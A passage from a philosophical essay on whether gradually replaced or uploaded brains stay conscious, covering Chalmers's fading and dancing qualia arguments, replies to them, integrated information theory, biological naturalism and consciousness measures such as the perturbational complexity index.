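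People who think that missing experience would reveal itself expect experience and normal behaviour to disappear together, a combination that Searle leaves out. Even if that happened, the doctors would have good reason to suspect an ordinary fault in the chips, as with the man in the joke who says "No".

### The fading qualia argument

Chalmers tries to show that experience would not disappear if the chips did their job perfectly. According to his principle of organisational invariance, two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences if they are in corresponding states at the time. The second condition is needed because a man's sleeping twin doesn't share his experiences. The principle doesn't apply to Searle's paralysed patient, whose brain no longer has its original organisation.

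Chalmers proposes the principle as a law of nature, and grants that one can imagine an unconscious isomorph without contradiction. This is not evidence against the principle, just as being able to imagine a world where relativity is false is not evidence against Einstein's theory.

His first argument for the principle runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon isomorph of a man named Dave, has no experience because it is made of silicon.
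2. Surgeons could turn Dave into a system like Robot by replacing one neuron at a time, and every system along the way would be an isomorph of Dave.
3. Dave's experience would then either vanish in a single step or fade over many steps.
4. It would not vanish in a single step, because this would require a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature.
5. It would not fade, because a rational, conscious person would then be wrong about almost everything they were experiencing.
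6. So the supposition is probably false, and Robot has experience.

If replacing a single neuron could end Dave's consciousness, somebody could turn his whole field of experience on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. Chalmers says that known fundamental laws contain no such jumps. Any particular threshold, such as a quarter or half of the neurons, would be arbitrary. The surgeons could also replace the crucial neuron bit by bit, and then everything Dave experiences might depend on a few molecules.

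Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, answers with the example of a vase hanging from a rope that somebody cuts fibre by fibre. At some point the rope snaps and the vase smashes on the floor. Chalmers replies to examples of this kind that a small cause can have a large effect, but only through many smaller, continuous changes, so there are always intermediate cases. By this reasoning, consciousness that ended the way the rope snaps would still fade.

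Sebastián and Martínez proposed a more exact example in 2024, which Mogensen discusses. Let H be how vivid a person's experience is, and let L be a number that falls as the number of active neurons falls. Suppose that H changes at the rate

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

When L is 0, vivid experience settles at H = 1. As L falls, H settles at lower and lower values, until it reaches about 0.71 at L = −¼. If L falls any further, H can settle only at 0, so at that point a tiny change in the number of neurons ends an experience that was still fairly vivid.

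Mogensen objects that nothing suggests vividness obeys such an equation, and that H still has to pass through every value between 0.71 and 0. But the drop might be brief. If it took a tenth of a second, a person would be dimly conscious and mistaken about it only for that long, which is much easier to believe than years of the same mistake. Blinking experience may not be absurd either. Mogensen points to evidence that ordinary perception may consist of separate frames with gaps between them, which we wouldn't notice because we wouldn't be conscious during them.

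The fifth step, about fading, concerns a system halfway between Dave and Robot, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Joe is at a basketball game. Where Dave would see bright red and yellow uniforms, Joe sees tepid pink and murky brown. He hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble, and where Dave would have a throbbing headache, he feels only the mildest twinge. But Joe exclaims about the bright uniforms, complains about the noise, and says that his head is killing him. He isn't lying, and if what someone judges depends on how their brain works, he also judges that all this is true.

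Experience does sometimes fade, as when people fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it. A drowsy man doesn't usually believe that he is wide awake, and he couldn't pass an eye test. Joe, however, can still tell apart every shade that Dave can, although many of those shades look the same to him. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that someone who is conscious, sensible and paying attention, as Joe is, could be so out of touch with his own experience, though he thinks it might be reasonable to say that Robot is wrong about its experience, since in a sense there is nobody there to be wrong.

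The argument extends to much stranger systems. Tiny people could replace the neurons one by one. They could then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of what each neuron would be doing, until a single person did all the work on paper. Chalmers says that if the causal organisation survived, the whole system would have experiences, although the person doing the paperwork would not feel them. Some readers will take this as a reason to look for a mistake in the argument. Chalmers replies that a hundred billion neurons do produce experience, even though that is equally hard to believe.

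### Thoughts that the brain does not share

Unlike Joe, Searle's patient knows that they are going blind and cannot say so. They aren't wrong about their experience, so step 5 doesn't obviously rule out their case. Chalmers answers that there is no room in the brain for the patient's horror. The remaining neurons are doing what they would have done if the patient had been enjoying the game, and Searle presumably doesn't think that the chips are having the extra thoughts. If the patient's beliefs still depended on physical states, they would have to follow a very odd rule, under which the same pattern of activity produced "Nice basketball game" in neurons and "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" in silicon.

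Chalmers makes an exception, however. He writes that beliefs must make some difference to how a system works unless one is "a dualist of a very strong variety". People who object that a non-physical influence might leave no trace have this kind of dualism in mind. If a person's thoughts as well as their sensations belong to an immaterial mind that need not affect the brain, the patient could be horrified while every neuron and chip carried on as usual. Chalmers's argument gives these dualists no reason to change their view, because it assumes that the view is false.

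Such a dualist must still explain why people's thoughts and words normally agree. Leibniz could not have accepted Searle's patient, because his doctrine of pre-established harmony holds that a soul's perceptions always correspond to what happens in its body. Another dualist could say that the correspondence holds only for living neurons. But if a mind can completely stop corresponding to its brain without any sign, it is unclear why this should happen only to people whose neurons have been replaced with chips. It might also happen to everyone who takes a common drug such as aspirin, and they would still say that they felt fine.

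Chalmers doesn't claim to have proved his principle, and says that proof is generally unavailable on questions about experience, where one can't even disprove the view that only one conscious being exists. He compares his thought experiments to Schrödinger's cat, which showed what supporters of each interpretation of quantum mechanics had to accept, though it did not establish any one interpretation. Someone can still deny that Robot has experience, but then has to accept that experience can be lost suddenly, that Joe is enormously mistaken about his own experience, or that some thoughts are independent of the brain.

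### The dancing qualia argument

Even if Joe's case shows that Robot has experiences, they might differ from Dave's. If Robot saw blue where Dave saw red, the systems in between could see intermediate colours. None of them would have to be badly mistaken, because each could experience all the distinctions it claimed to. Chalmers therefore adds another argument, which uses something like Moravec's button.

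Suppose two isomorphs could look at the same apple and one would see red while the other saw blue. The surgeons replace Dave's brain a tenth at a time. Ten steps that were each too small to notice could not take him from red to blue, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. For simplicity, suppose this is the difference between Dave, who sees red, and Bill, who has silicon in one tenth of his brain and sees blue. The surgeons now install a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in Dave's head, beside the neurons that do the same job. A switch decides which of the two acts on the rest of his brain.

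When Dave flips the switch, he becomes almost exactly like Bill, so the apple on his desk should look blue to him. When he flips it back, the apple should look red again. But both circuits send out the same signals, so Dave doesn't react, and his attention doesn't wander. Chalmers finds this harder to accept than Joe's mistake, because an attentive, rational man would fail to notice that the colour he sees has changed.

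He adds that molecules in a living brain change constantly without altering what the neurons do. If experience depended on such details, everyone's experience of colour might already be shifting constantly. Biological theorists can reply that experience depends on the general kind of material, not on each molecule. A puddle, for example, stays wet when some of its molecules evaporate and others condense.

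Chalmers limits the switch to a small part of the brain, because replacing half of it might create a new person who had never seen the apple as red and so had no change to notice. He admits that the argument can't exclude tiny differences, such as one between two dark reds separated by a chain of indistinguishable shades. He also leaves open whether an isomorph that ran much faster, or had a different history, might see different colours, though he finds neither idea attractive.

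The switch might also alternate between vivid experience and none at all. Dave would then be unconscious whenever the silicon circuit was active, so he would not be wrong about his experience at the time. Afterwards he would falsely remember an unbroken view of the apple, but this is a less peculiar mistake than failing to notice a change while conscious. Chalmers once considered dancing qualia the stronger argument, but Mogensen notes that Chalmers now prefers fading qualia.

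Aides thinks that Dave might notice something. If neurons are partly random, the states of the living circuit and its replacement will diverge, even if both have exactly the right probabilities. Dave might then notice the switching, just as alternating between the frames of two slightly different videos may produce an obvious flicker even if each video looks normal. The surgeons could check for this by switching between two copies of the same living circuit. If Dave noticed the same effect, silicon would not be the cause. They could also match the states of the two circuits just before each switch.

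Chalmers sees no point in doing the experiment, because he already knows that the subject would report a constant red. Yet he also says people would find this report hard to dispute as evidence. It is difficult to see why, because biological theorists who accept that the two circuits send the same signals expect the same report. They doubt that Dave would notice a change in his experience, and the experiment doesn't test this.

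### How wrong a conscious person can be

Both of Chalmers's arguments depend on the claim that conscious people are generally right about their own experience when they are rational and paying attention. People with Anton's syndrome, who are blind but insist they can see, look like counterexamples. Chalmers replies that their way of forming beliefs is damaged, so they might believe almost anything. Joe, by contrast, makes no strange inferences and shows no sign of a disorder.

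According to Mogensen, Block rejects this reply in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023). One could naturally say that Joe does have a disorder, because his introspection gives him completely wrong answers. Chalmers says that Joe's introspection works as well as Dave's because Joe is Dave's isomorph. Block objects that this begs the question, because it assumes that whether a mind works properly depends only on its functional organisation, which is close to what the argument is supposed to establish.

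A fuel gauge illustrates Block's point. If someone drains the petrol from a car's half-full tank and refills it to the same level with water, the gauge still works properly and reads half full, but the driver can no longer use it to tell how much fuel is left. Joe's introspection may likewise work perfectly as a mechanism but be useless as a guide to his experience.

Mogensen agrees that Chalmers needs to support this premise better. But he thinks Joe's case is obviously bizarre, and wouldn't be surprised if somebody found a way to repair the argument.

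Eric Schwitzgebel, who co-wrote the paper on Schneider's tests, has argued that ordinary people may already make mistakes like Joe's. Some say that they constantly experience a wide, detailed visual scene along with sounds, the feeling of their shoes and much else. Others say that they experience only the one or two things they are attending to. If people's experiences are broadly alike, one group must be badly wrong. People could easily make such a mistake, because thinking about their shoes may produce a feeling that wasn't there before, just as opening a refrigerator turns on the light.

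People also miss large changes in what they see. In some experiments, they fail to notice that they are talking to a different person after a brief interruption. Functionalists can fairly reply that people could have noticed these changes if they had attended to the right things, whereas Dave could not notice the changing apple however hard he tried. Schwitzgebel answers that the thought experiment is set up to prevent Dave from noticing. A brain in a vat that received exactly the signals it would get from a real body could not notice the difference either, and nobody concludes that its surroundings must be normal.

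To illustrate, he imagines that one part of the brain does the introspecting. When a woman wonders whether she is thirsty, this part sends a signal to another region, which normally produces the feeling of thirst, and receives a signal back. Now suppose that chips replace the second region and, by design, return the same signal the neurons would have. The woman judges that she is as thirsty as ever, whether or not the chips feel anything. Real introspection is more complicated, but the same thing would happen in any system in which one part gets its information about another from signals that the chips reproduce.

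In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Schwitzgebel says the argument is meant to persuade people who suspect that Robot has no experience even though it says it does. He asks why they should expect Joe, who is well on the way to becoming Robot, to be right about his own experience. If they think an unconscious system can't really introspect, they should wonder whether Joe can. Or they may think that Robot introspects but gets the wrong answer, in which case Joe might too. Replacing the neurons gradually doesn't protect Joe from error, since people often slide into an error they would have noticed if it had happened all at once.

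Chalmers can answer that his argument rests on a general fact about conscious beings rather than on Joe's word. Robot, if it is unconscious, is not a counterexample, because the fact concerns only conscious beings. But all the evidence for that fact comes from creatures with brains made entirely of living cells. A biological theorist can say that human beings judge their experience accurately because the same neurons produce both the experience and the judgements about it. Once chips have replaced some of those neurons, the general fact may no longer hold.

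One could object that it would then be a remarkable coincidence that evolution produced beings who are right about their experience, when functionally identical beings could have been wrong. But the coincidence would be smaller than it looks, because evolution could only produce beings made of living cells. If those cells produce both experience and accurate judgements about it, the half-silicon beings who could have been wrong were never a possible outcome of evolution.

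### An experience with a vague boundary

Mogensen accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that conscious people are generally right about their experience, but argues that a biological theorist can still resist the replacement argument. His reply depends on the idea that it may be vague whether a system is conscious.

Suppose sculptors replace the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time, without changing its shape. The statue is clearly a bronze of Aristotle at first and clearly isn't at the end. Somewhere in between, there is no definite answer to whether it is one, but at no stage is it a bronze of Plato.

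Mogensen suggests that Dave's experience might be like the bronze. Suppose that his experience of the game just is a certain overall pattern of brain activity. As chips replace his neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it gradually becomes less clear that the pattern is brain activity. In the middle of the process, it is indefinite whether Joe has Dave's full, vivid experience, and definite that he has no other experience, such as a fainter one. So if Joe has any experience, he is right to call it vivid, and nobody who definitely has an experience is mistaken about it.

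According to supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Suppose the minimum proportion of its neurons that a system must keep to count as a brain could reasonably be set anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent. A system with 70 per cent of its neurons would then definitely be a brain, and one with 30 per cent definitely would not. One with 50 per cent would be a brain on about half of the acceptable definitions. It would not be true of any particular neuron that replacing it ended Dave's experience, because the neuron would differ from one definition to another.

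Every acceptable definition puts the boundary at some neuron, so the theory still implies that there is a neuron whose replacement ends the experience, even though this isn't true of any particular neuron. Other philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, and on their view Dave's experience really would vanish in one step.

Mogensen tries to make this less alarming by imagining that he writes the sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, pressing more and more lightly, until he leaves no mark. The writing becomes fainter, but as long as there is a sentence at all, the socks it describes are just as bright. Similarly, whatever carries Dave's experience might weaken while the experience continued to present bright uniforms, right up to the moment it presented nothing. Since people mostly learn what their experience is like from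 what it presents, Dave could hardly be blamed for not noticing the weakening.

The order of replacement creates a problem for this reply. Suppose the surgeons first replace all the neurons that carry visual information and leave the rest alone. One might expect Joe to hear the crowd as Dave would but see nothing. He would then definitely be conscious but wrong about whether he could see, so the fading qualia argument would work again.

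To avoid this, Mogensen needs an assumption he calls neural holism, which is that the parts of the overall pattern, such as the activity that carries sounds, produce experience only because they belong to a whole pattern of the right kind. If so, Joe can't lose his sight and keep hearing, because the same pattern still binds sights and sounds together, and whether he hears anything depends on whether the whole pattern still counts as brain activity. People with damage to the visual cortex, by contrast, can hear without seeing because their brains form a whole pattern that leaves out visual information.

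Some philosophers will reject the claim that there can be borderline cases of experience. Chalmers finds it hard to believe, since it seems that there either is or isn't something it is like to be Joe. Mogensen answers that evolution led from single cells to humans by very small changes, and that a sharp line between unconscious and conscious ancestors would be very implausible. Anyone who thinks that experience is a form of brain activity also has to accept that "brain activity" is vague.

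Holism is easier to deny. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme, for example, thinks activity confined to the back of the brain can produce a visual experience without the rest. But if he is right, people may have visual experiences that never reach the parts of the brain that report them, which would undermine Chalmers's claim that people can generally tell what they are experiencing. Chalmers himself accepts a form of holism about experience, so he can't easily use the fading qualia argument against a biological theorist who accepts it too. Mogensen allows that somebody may find a way to reject holism without giving up the claim about introspection.

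### Schneider's chip test

Susan Schneider proposes using gradual replacement as an actual test. In her Chip Test, surgeons replace part of a living person's brain with chips, and the person examines their own experience. If the experience stays as vivid as before, the chips can support consciousness. If it fades or part of it disappears, they can't, or at least not well enough.

Udell and Schwitzgebel find the same "audience problem" here as in the AI Consciousness Test. If the chips work as intended, they will send the rest of the brain the signals the neurons would have sent, and the person will say that nothing has changed. Onlookers who had doubts about the chips therefore have no reason to trust that report.

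A report of lost experience would be hard to interpret. Suppose that a man with a new chip in his visual cortex says that everything has turned grey. The chip may lack whatever makes neurons produce colour experience, or it may fail to pass on information about colour. The surgeons could ask him to sort coloured cards. If he sorts them badly, the chip is probably losing information. If he sorts them perfectly and still insists that they all look grey, the chip may not be producing colour experience, but the fault may instead lie in the connection between the chip and the parts of his brain that produce speech.

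A favourable report from a patient with an electronic implant may imply little about whether the implant is conscious. Cochlear implants, for example, turn sound into electrical signals that stimulate the auditory nerve, and many deaf people who have them report hearing speech. These reports are good evidence that electronics can supply signals to a brain that hears, but they are not evidence that the electronics hear anything, since the patient's auditory cortex is still made of neurons. A chip in the cortex would be closer to the disputed case, but the same doubt would apply as long as living tissue remained and received the right signals.

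Even so, engineers could learn a lot from Schneider's test about how well chips work. The test could also count against interactionists who predict that the patient will lose abilities that no chip can restore. But it can't settle the disagreement between functionalists and biological theorists who expect the same behaviour.

### Whether the subject could learn more than the onlookers

Someone might volunteer to have their brain replaced piece by piece, hoping to learn through introspection whether they stay conscious, which nobody else can observe. A reader commenting on the online announcement of Mogensen's paper argued that this may not work, because introspection responds only to causal details that a brain and its simulation share, and so gives the brain no more reason to believe in its own experience than it gives the simulation.

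Chalmers's earlier view, that having a pain is already evidence of it, suggests a different answer. If the volunteer still feels pain after the operation, they have evidence that the onlookers lack, and can be sure that at least one system with chips in its brain is conscious. If they feel nothing, they still form the belief that all is well, and no conscious subject is there to find out otherwise. The volunteer can therefore learn that they are still conscious, but not that they have lost consciousness. They also can't show the onlookers that they are conscious, because they would say the same thing in either case.

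A person can also know that he is conscious without knowing whether his experience has changed. To tell whether the apple looks different after the switch, Dave has to remember how it looked before. His memory is a physical record, and his brain reads it in the same way whichever circuit is active. If the silicon circuit is active when he tries to recall the red he saw a minute ago, he may picture blue instead and judge that it perfectly matches how the apple looks now.

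Chalmers predicts in *Mind Uploading* that gradual uploading will convince most people that uploads are conscious. Once people have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains who behave normally, he expects them to take the idea that these people are zombies no more seriously than the same idea about people of another ethnicity or gender. He is probably right about what people will believe, but if biological theorists are right, friends and relatives without experience would be just as convincing.

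Patients occasionally wake during an operation while drugs keep their muscles paralysed. The surgeons may notice nothing, but the patient may later describe what the surgeons said, because hearing it left a memory in the patient's brain. The surgeons in the thought experiment could try to get a similar report by putting the original neurons back, in the states they would have reached if they had stayed in use.

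Joe would have nothing new to say, because his brain would hold the same memories as if the chips had never been there. He would remember bright uniforms and a loud crowd. Searle's patient would also say that nothing had happened, unless their mind had kept its own memories and could act on living neurons again. In that case, the patient might report having been blind and unable to say so.

If many patients said this without knowing when their chips had been active, and could correctly identify those times, it would be striking evidence for interactionist dualism, provided the surgeons had ruled out physical differences in the restored neurons. If no patient ever said it, that would count against interactionists who expected such reports. But it would not show whether experience had continued, faded or disappeared while the chips were active, because functionalists, biological theorists and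 dualists who think experience has no physical effects would all have expected the patients to say nothing unusual.

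## Evidence other than inputs and outputs

Surgeons who replaced a brain piece by piece would learn little from what the patient said about his experience, because every theory predicts that he would say the same things. Investigators could instead examine what an upload is made of and how its parts affect one another, since these can differ from a person's brain even when the upload and the person say the same things. But they would need to know which of these internal facts matter for experience, and most of what scientists know about that comes from people who could say what they felt.

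### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory starts from experience rather than from the brain. *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* explains that the theory takes a few features every experience is supposed to have and turns each into a requirement on physical systems. One of these features is integration. A man who sees a red rose has one experience, not separate experiences of its colour and shape. The theory therefore requires the physical basis of his experience to be more than a collection of independent parts.

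Two switches, A and B, might update once a second, each taking on the state the other has just had. Cutting the wires between them would change what both do next, so the pair has some integrated information, written φ. If each switch only repeats its own last state, there is no connection to cut, and φ is zero for the pair. It is also zero if A affects B but B never affects A, because influence has to run both ways across every possible cut. Where several overlapping sets of parts have some φ, only the set with the most counts as conscious. The pattern of causes and effects within that set is supposed to determine what the experience is like, and a second number, Φ, measures how much of this pattern there is.

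The theory explains why the cerebellum seems to contribute nothing to experience, even though it has more neurons than the cortex. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) attributes this to the cerebellum's separate modules and mostly one-way wiring. The theory also explains why people lose consciousness in deep sleep, when cortical neurons stay active but affect one another less.

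Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, use the theory to argue that a computer can simulate a system exactly without sharing its experience. Their example compares two systems built from logic gates, components that turn on-off inputs into an on-off output. One system has four gates, P, Q, R and S. The other is a simple computer with 117 gates, which uses a program stored in its memory to simulate everything the four gates do.

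According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), which applies the theory to free will, the four gates form a single whole with φ above zero, while the computer as a whole has a φ of zero. Some parts of the computer, such as its clock and memory registers, have integrated information of their own. But their causal structures are trivial and would be the same if the computer were simulating some other system. So if the four gates have a tiny experience, nothing in the computer has one like it. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer might simulate all the neurons in somebody's brain without having that person's experience.

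Nobody could check this for a real upload by calculating φ. Four gates can form 15 sets of one or more gates, and 117 gates can form about 1.7 × 10³⁵. An investigator can rule out many sets at once by finding a cut that influence crosses in only one direction, but a brain has billions of neurons. In a 2014 draft paper, Tononi and Christof Koch therefore say only that they "suspect" a computer running a brain simulation would break up into many small units, partly because each digital component connects to few others.

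*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that, under the theory, a silicon brain with nearly the same physical causal structure as a natural one would be conscious in the way we are. It therefore matters how engineers gradually replace a patient's neurons. If they replace each neuron with a chip and wire the chips together as the neurons were, the patient might keep all of his experience. If the devices instead send their processing by radio to a conventional computer, as Chalmers imagined, he might lose it, though he would say the same things in either case.

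Functionalists can object that this conclusion depends on the theory behind it. Kanai and Ma (2026) reply to Findlay and colleagues in this way in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They agree that matching inputs and outputs is not enough, since a lookup table could do that. In their view, a system shares a person's experience if it has the same internal organisation and the states that make up this organisation are real differences in the machine, not labels chosen by an observer. Researchers could test for this by changing the stored value that stands for a neuron and checking whether the values for its neighbours later change as the neighbours themselves would have. A simulation that passed every such test would have the relevant organisation, even though programmers call it a simulation. Kanai and Ma do not claim that any existing computer would pass.

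Functionalists and proponents of integrated information theory disagree about which parts to count. In the 117-gate computer, changing the stored value of P changes the later value of Q just as it would in the original, so a functionalist can treat the two values as parts that affect each other. Under integrated information theory, the parts are the physical gates, and the effect passes through shared circuitry one step at a time. Examining the computer more closely would not settle the disagreement, because both sides already agree about what every gate does.

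### Systems that give the same reports

In 2019 Doerig and colleagues argued that no experiment could support a theory of this kind. Their unfolding argument starts from the fact that a feedforward network, in which signals only move forward, can imitate a recurrent network, in which they also loop back. Hanson and Walker (2020) summarise the result in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*: for any conscious system with feedback and Φ above zero, there is a feedforward system that behaves identically and has a Φ of zero.

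A simple alarm shows how this works. The alarm has to stay on once a sensor has detected a flash of light. A recurrent version needs one unit, which keeps itself on by feeding its output back to itself. A feedforward version passes the sensor's readings down a line of relays, one relay per second, and a final unit sounds the alarm if any relay holds a flash. With 1,000 relays, the two versions behave alike for about 1,000 seconds after a flash. The reading then leaves the last relay and the feedforward alarm stops. A feedforward version of a brain would be enormous, but in principle it could behave like the brain for the length of any experiment.

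Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people report, and the unfolded brain would give the same reports as the original. Doerig and colleagues conclude that a theory on which only one of them is conscious is either false or scientifically untestable.

*Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2020) extends the argument far beyond integrated information theory. An experimenter who tests a theory of consciousness records what happens inside a subject's brain and what she reports. The theory predicts her experience from the brain data, and the experimenter infers it from her report. If the inferred experience is not among those the theory allows, either the prediction or the inference must be wrong.

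The woman could be replaced with a system that gives the same report but differs inside, so that the theory predicts something incompatible with its prediction for her. The experimenter would draw the same inference as before, because the report has not changed, and the two predictions cannot both agree with that inference. If both say "I see a rose", but the theory predicts that the woman sees a rose and the substitute sees nothing, then either the theory is wrong about the substitute or the substitute's report is misleading. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if internal data can always vary in this way while reports stay fixed, then either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false.

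A theory could avoid this by tying its predictions so closely to reports that the two always agree. If consciousness is whatever a system can report, no substitution will produce a mismatch. But then no other experiment could produce one either, and according to Kleiner and Hoel's second theorem, such a theory is either already false or impossible to falsify. They contrast this with temperature. A physicist can measure how fast the molecules in a gas are moving, then check a theory of temperature with a thermometer, whereas no instrument gives separate access to experience.

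Functionalists who look beyond behaviour face the same argument. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) replaces a program with the shortest program that computes the same function, much as the programmers in an earlier example optimised an upload without changing what it did. If a theory implies that the two programs differ in experience, its prediction changes while the report stays the same. If it implies that they never differ, the details of the original program have no bearing on its predictions. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) argues that no such substitutions exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. This defence can protect a theory only if any change that alters its prediction would also alter the report.

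An upload is a substitution of this kind, so the argument seems to count against anyone who trusts a woman's reports but doubts her upload's. Defenders of integrated information theory answer that her reports are better evidence than the upload's. According to Albantakis, healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, but a substituted system couldn't. A reader of the theory knows that he sees roses when he says he does, and he has good reason to think the same of other people with similar brains, but he has no such reason to think it of an unfolded network.

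Kleiner and Hoel reply that if only human reports count, an octopus behaving as if it were hurt could never be evidence against a theory that denied it pain. This is a fair objection to ignoring animals altogether, but one can give an animal's behaviour some weight without giving the same behaviour equal weight in every system. An upload complains of headaches because engineers copied someone who did, whereas an octopus's writhing is not copied from anyone.

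Their other reply is harder to answer. Experimenters can disturb a living brain, with magnetic pulses for instance, and might find ways to change the property that a theory ties to consciousness while the person's reports stay the same. Integrated information theory is an obvious candidate for such a test, because it predicts that a silent neuron can contribute to experience as long as it could have fired. Disabling that neuron should then change what the person experiences. But if no other neuron fires differently as a result, the person cannot say anything different. The experimenter will notice a change only if disabling the neuron also affects other cells, and a critic could then attribute the changed report to those cells.

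Some of integrated information theory's predictions are easier to test. In 2025 a large collaboration published a study comparing it with global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures. Some results agreed with each theory, but others went against both. For example, the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony at the back of the cortex that integrated information theory had led them to expect. Experiments on people can therefore count against the theory, but they cannot show whether it also holds for machines that give the same reports for different reasons.

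### What living tissue might contribute

Biological theorists would look at what an upload is made of. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues for taking seriously the possibility that only living things are conscious. On his account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its predictions. Its most basic use of prediction is to keep the body alive by controlling things like temperature and blood sugar, and emotions are how this control feels from the inside. Staying alive also requires each cell to keep rebuilding itself. He thinks experience may depend on all of these processes together, and not just on the calculations a programmer could extract from them.

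He also doubts that a brain can be divided into software and hardware. Engineers designed computers to keep the program separate from the machine, so the same program can run on many of them. In a brain, a neuron's activity changes its structure and chemistry, which in turn change its activity. Timing also matters to a brain, which would die if it paused for ten minutes, while a computer could pause for a year between two steps of a calculation and still get the same answer.

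Block's *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025) distinguishes the computational roles that brain processes play from the biological mechanisms that fill those roles. Experience might require the mechanisms, a possibility Block thinks the leading theories have neglected. An investigator who gives most weight to roles will think a sophisticated computer is more likely to be conscious than a simple animal, while one who gives most weight to mechanisms will think the opposite, since even a simple animal may have neurons much like ours. They will disagree most about an upload, which fills all the same roles without any of the biological mechanisms.

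Neither argument identifies a particular ingredient that experience needs. Kanai and Ma insist that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must say which structure it lacks. A biological theorist can answer "metabolism", but an upload could include a simulated metabolism that affected its simulated neurons just as real metabolism affects real ones. The theorist then has to explain why the metabolism must be real. Simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, but that doesn't explain why keeping something alive should matter to the experience of seeing a rose.

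Schwitzgebel offers a different reply in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025). He asks us to imagine a universe with at least a thousand species, made of all sorts of materials, that build complex societies and talk about their plans. It would be a suspicious coincidence if only those with neurons like ours were conscious, just as it would be if we lived at the exact centre of the universe. This gives some reason to doubt that neurons are special. But the argument applies less well to uploads, because each alien species developed its abilities independently, whereas an upload has its abilities only because engineers copied them from a creature with neurons. Schwitzgebel rejects the simpler argument that a functional duplicate of a person must be conscious, citing Cao's and Godfrey-Smith's doubts about silicon and his own about introspection.

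*Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) gives biological theorists some support by noting that a complex, integrated function such as consciousness may constrain the fine details of a system more than functions that divide into simpler ones do. In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024), McClelland thinks that the biological and functional camps both overestimate what we can conclude from the evidence, and that agnosticism is the only justifiable position on artificial consciousness.

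Experiments on people can narrow down the biological candidates a little. After several weeks without food, a person's brain gets more than half its energy from ketone bodies, which the liver makes from fat, instead of glucose. People in this condition still report seeing, feeling and thinking, so experience evidently doesn't depend on burning glucose. A biological theorist can easily accept this, because the brain is still alive. But the only way to remove metabolism altogether and keep the same pattern of firing is to replace the neurons with something else, and if the replacements fire as the neurons did, the person will report that nothing has changed. As with integrated information theory, evidence from people might therefore eliminate some versions of a biological theory, but no test would show whether the surviving version is right about uploads.

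### A measure of consciousness that works in people

Doctors need to know whether patients who cannot speak or move are conscious, so researchers have developed measures that don't require the patient to respond. One of the most successful is the perturbational complexity index, which Casali and colleagues introduced in 2013. A magnetic pulse through the skull sets off activity in one patch of cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record how the activity spreads. The researchers repeat this a few hundred times to separate the brain's response from background activity. They convert the response into a table of ones and zeros that shows where and when the pulse had a significant effect. They then measure how far a computer can compress the table.

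In deep sleep, the pulse often produces a large wave that stays near its starting point or looks much the same everywhere, so the table compresses well and the index is low. In an awake brain, the activity spreads to many areas that each respond differently, so the table is hard to compress and the index is high. The idea came loosely from integrated information theory, since a high index requires areas that influence one another without all doing the same thing. *Are we ever aware of concepts?* describes such analyses of sleeping and brain-damaged people as only indirectly based on Φ, so their success does not directly test the theory.

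To find a threshold, Casarotto and colleagues (2016) measured 150 people, some healthy and others recovering from brain injuries, whose state of consciousness the researchers thought they knew. They counted people as conscious if they were awake and could say they were conscious, or if they were unresponsive while dreaming or under the anaesthetic ketamine but described experiences afterwards. They counted people as unconscious if they were in deep sleep or under other anaesthetics and reported nothing on waking. A threshold of 0.31 separated the two groups without error. Using this threshold, the researchers then classed 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients as conscious, along with 9 of 43 patients whose doctors had seen no sign of awareness.

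The index can be used on a patient who reports nothing, but its threshold was set using other people's reports. That seems reasonable for patients with human brains, although the reports may be incomplete, because a person can have an experience in deep sleep and forget it by morning. It is much less clear what the threshold would mean for an upload.

Engineers could apply the index to an upload in two ways. They could simulate a magnetic pulse in the simulated cortex and calculate what the electrodes would have recorded. If the copy is accurate, the upload will get the same score as the person, for the same reason that it will say the same things. The score would help to check the copying, but it would be no further evidence about whether the upload has experiences. Alternatively, they could disturb the physical computer, for example by changing the charge in some of its transistors. The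 result would depend on which transistors they chose, how often they took readings, and whether the machine corrected the error or crashed. There is no reason to expect a cutoff of 0.31 to separate conscious from unconscious computers, because none of the 150 subjects was a computer.

Some ordinary programs would easily pass such a test. Websites store passwords in scrambled form, using functions designed so that changing one digit of the input changes about half the digits of the output, in no simple pattern. Making the same change to the same input always has the same effect, so the effect isn't noise. A table of these effects would hardly compress, yet nobody thinks that scrambling a password involves experience.

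Schwitzgebel explains that the people researchers study all have living cells, animal drives and a particular evolutionary history. If some feature goes with consciousness in these people, the researchers have shown only that it is a good sign of consciousness in creatures that also have all of those things. An upload has a person's complex responses but not the living cells, and further tests on people can't reveal whether the cells are necessary.

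### Joining an upload to a living brain

The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe proposes to let a living person find out through their own experience whether an upload is conscious. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Afterwards, each hemisphere seems to see only what lies on the opposite side of where the patient is looking. A patient whose left hemisphere controls speech may say he saw nothing when a picture appears on his left, yet pick out the matching object with his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls.

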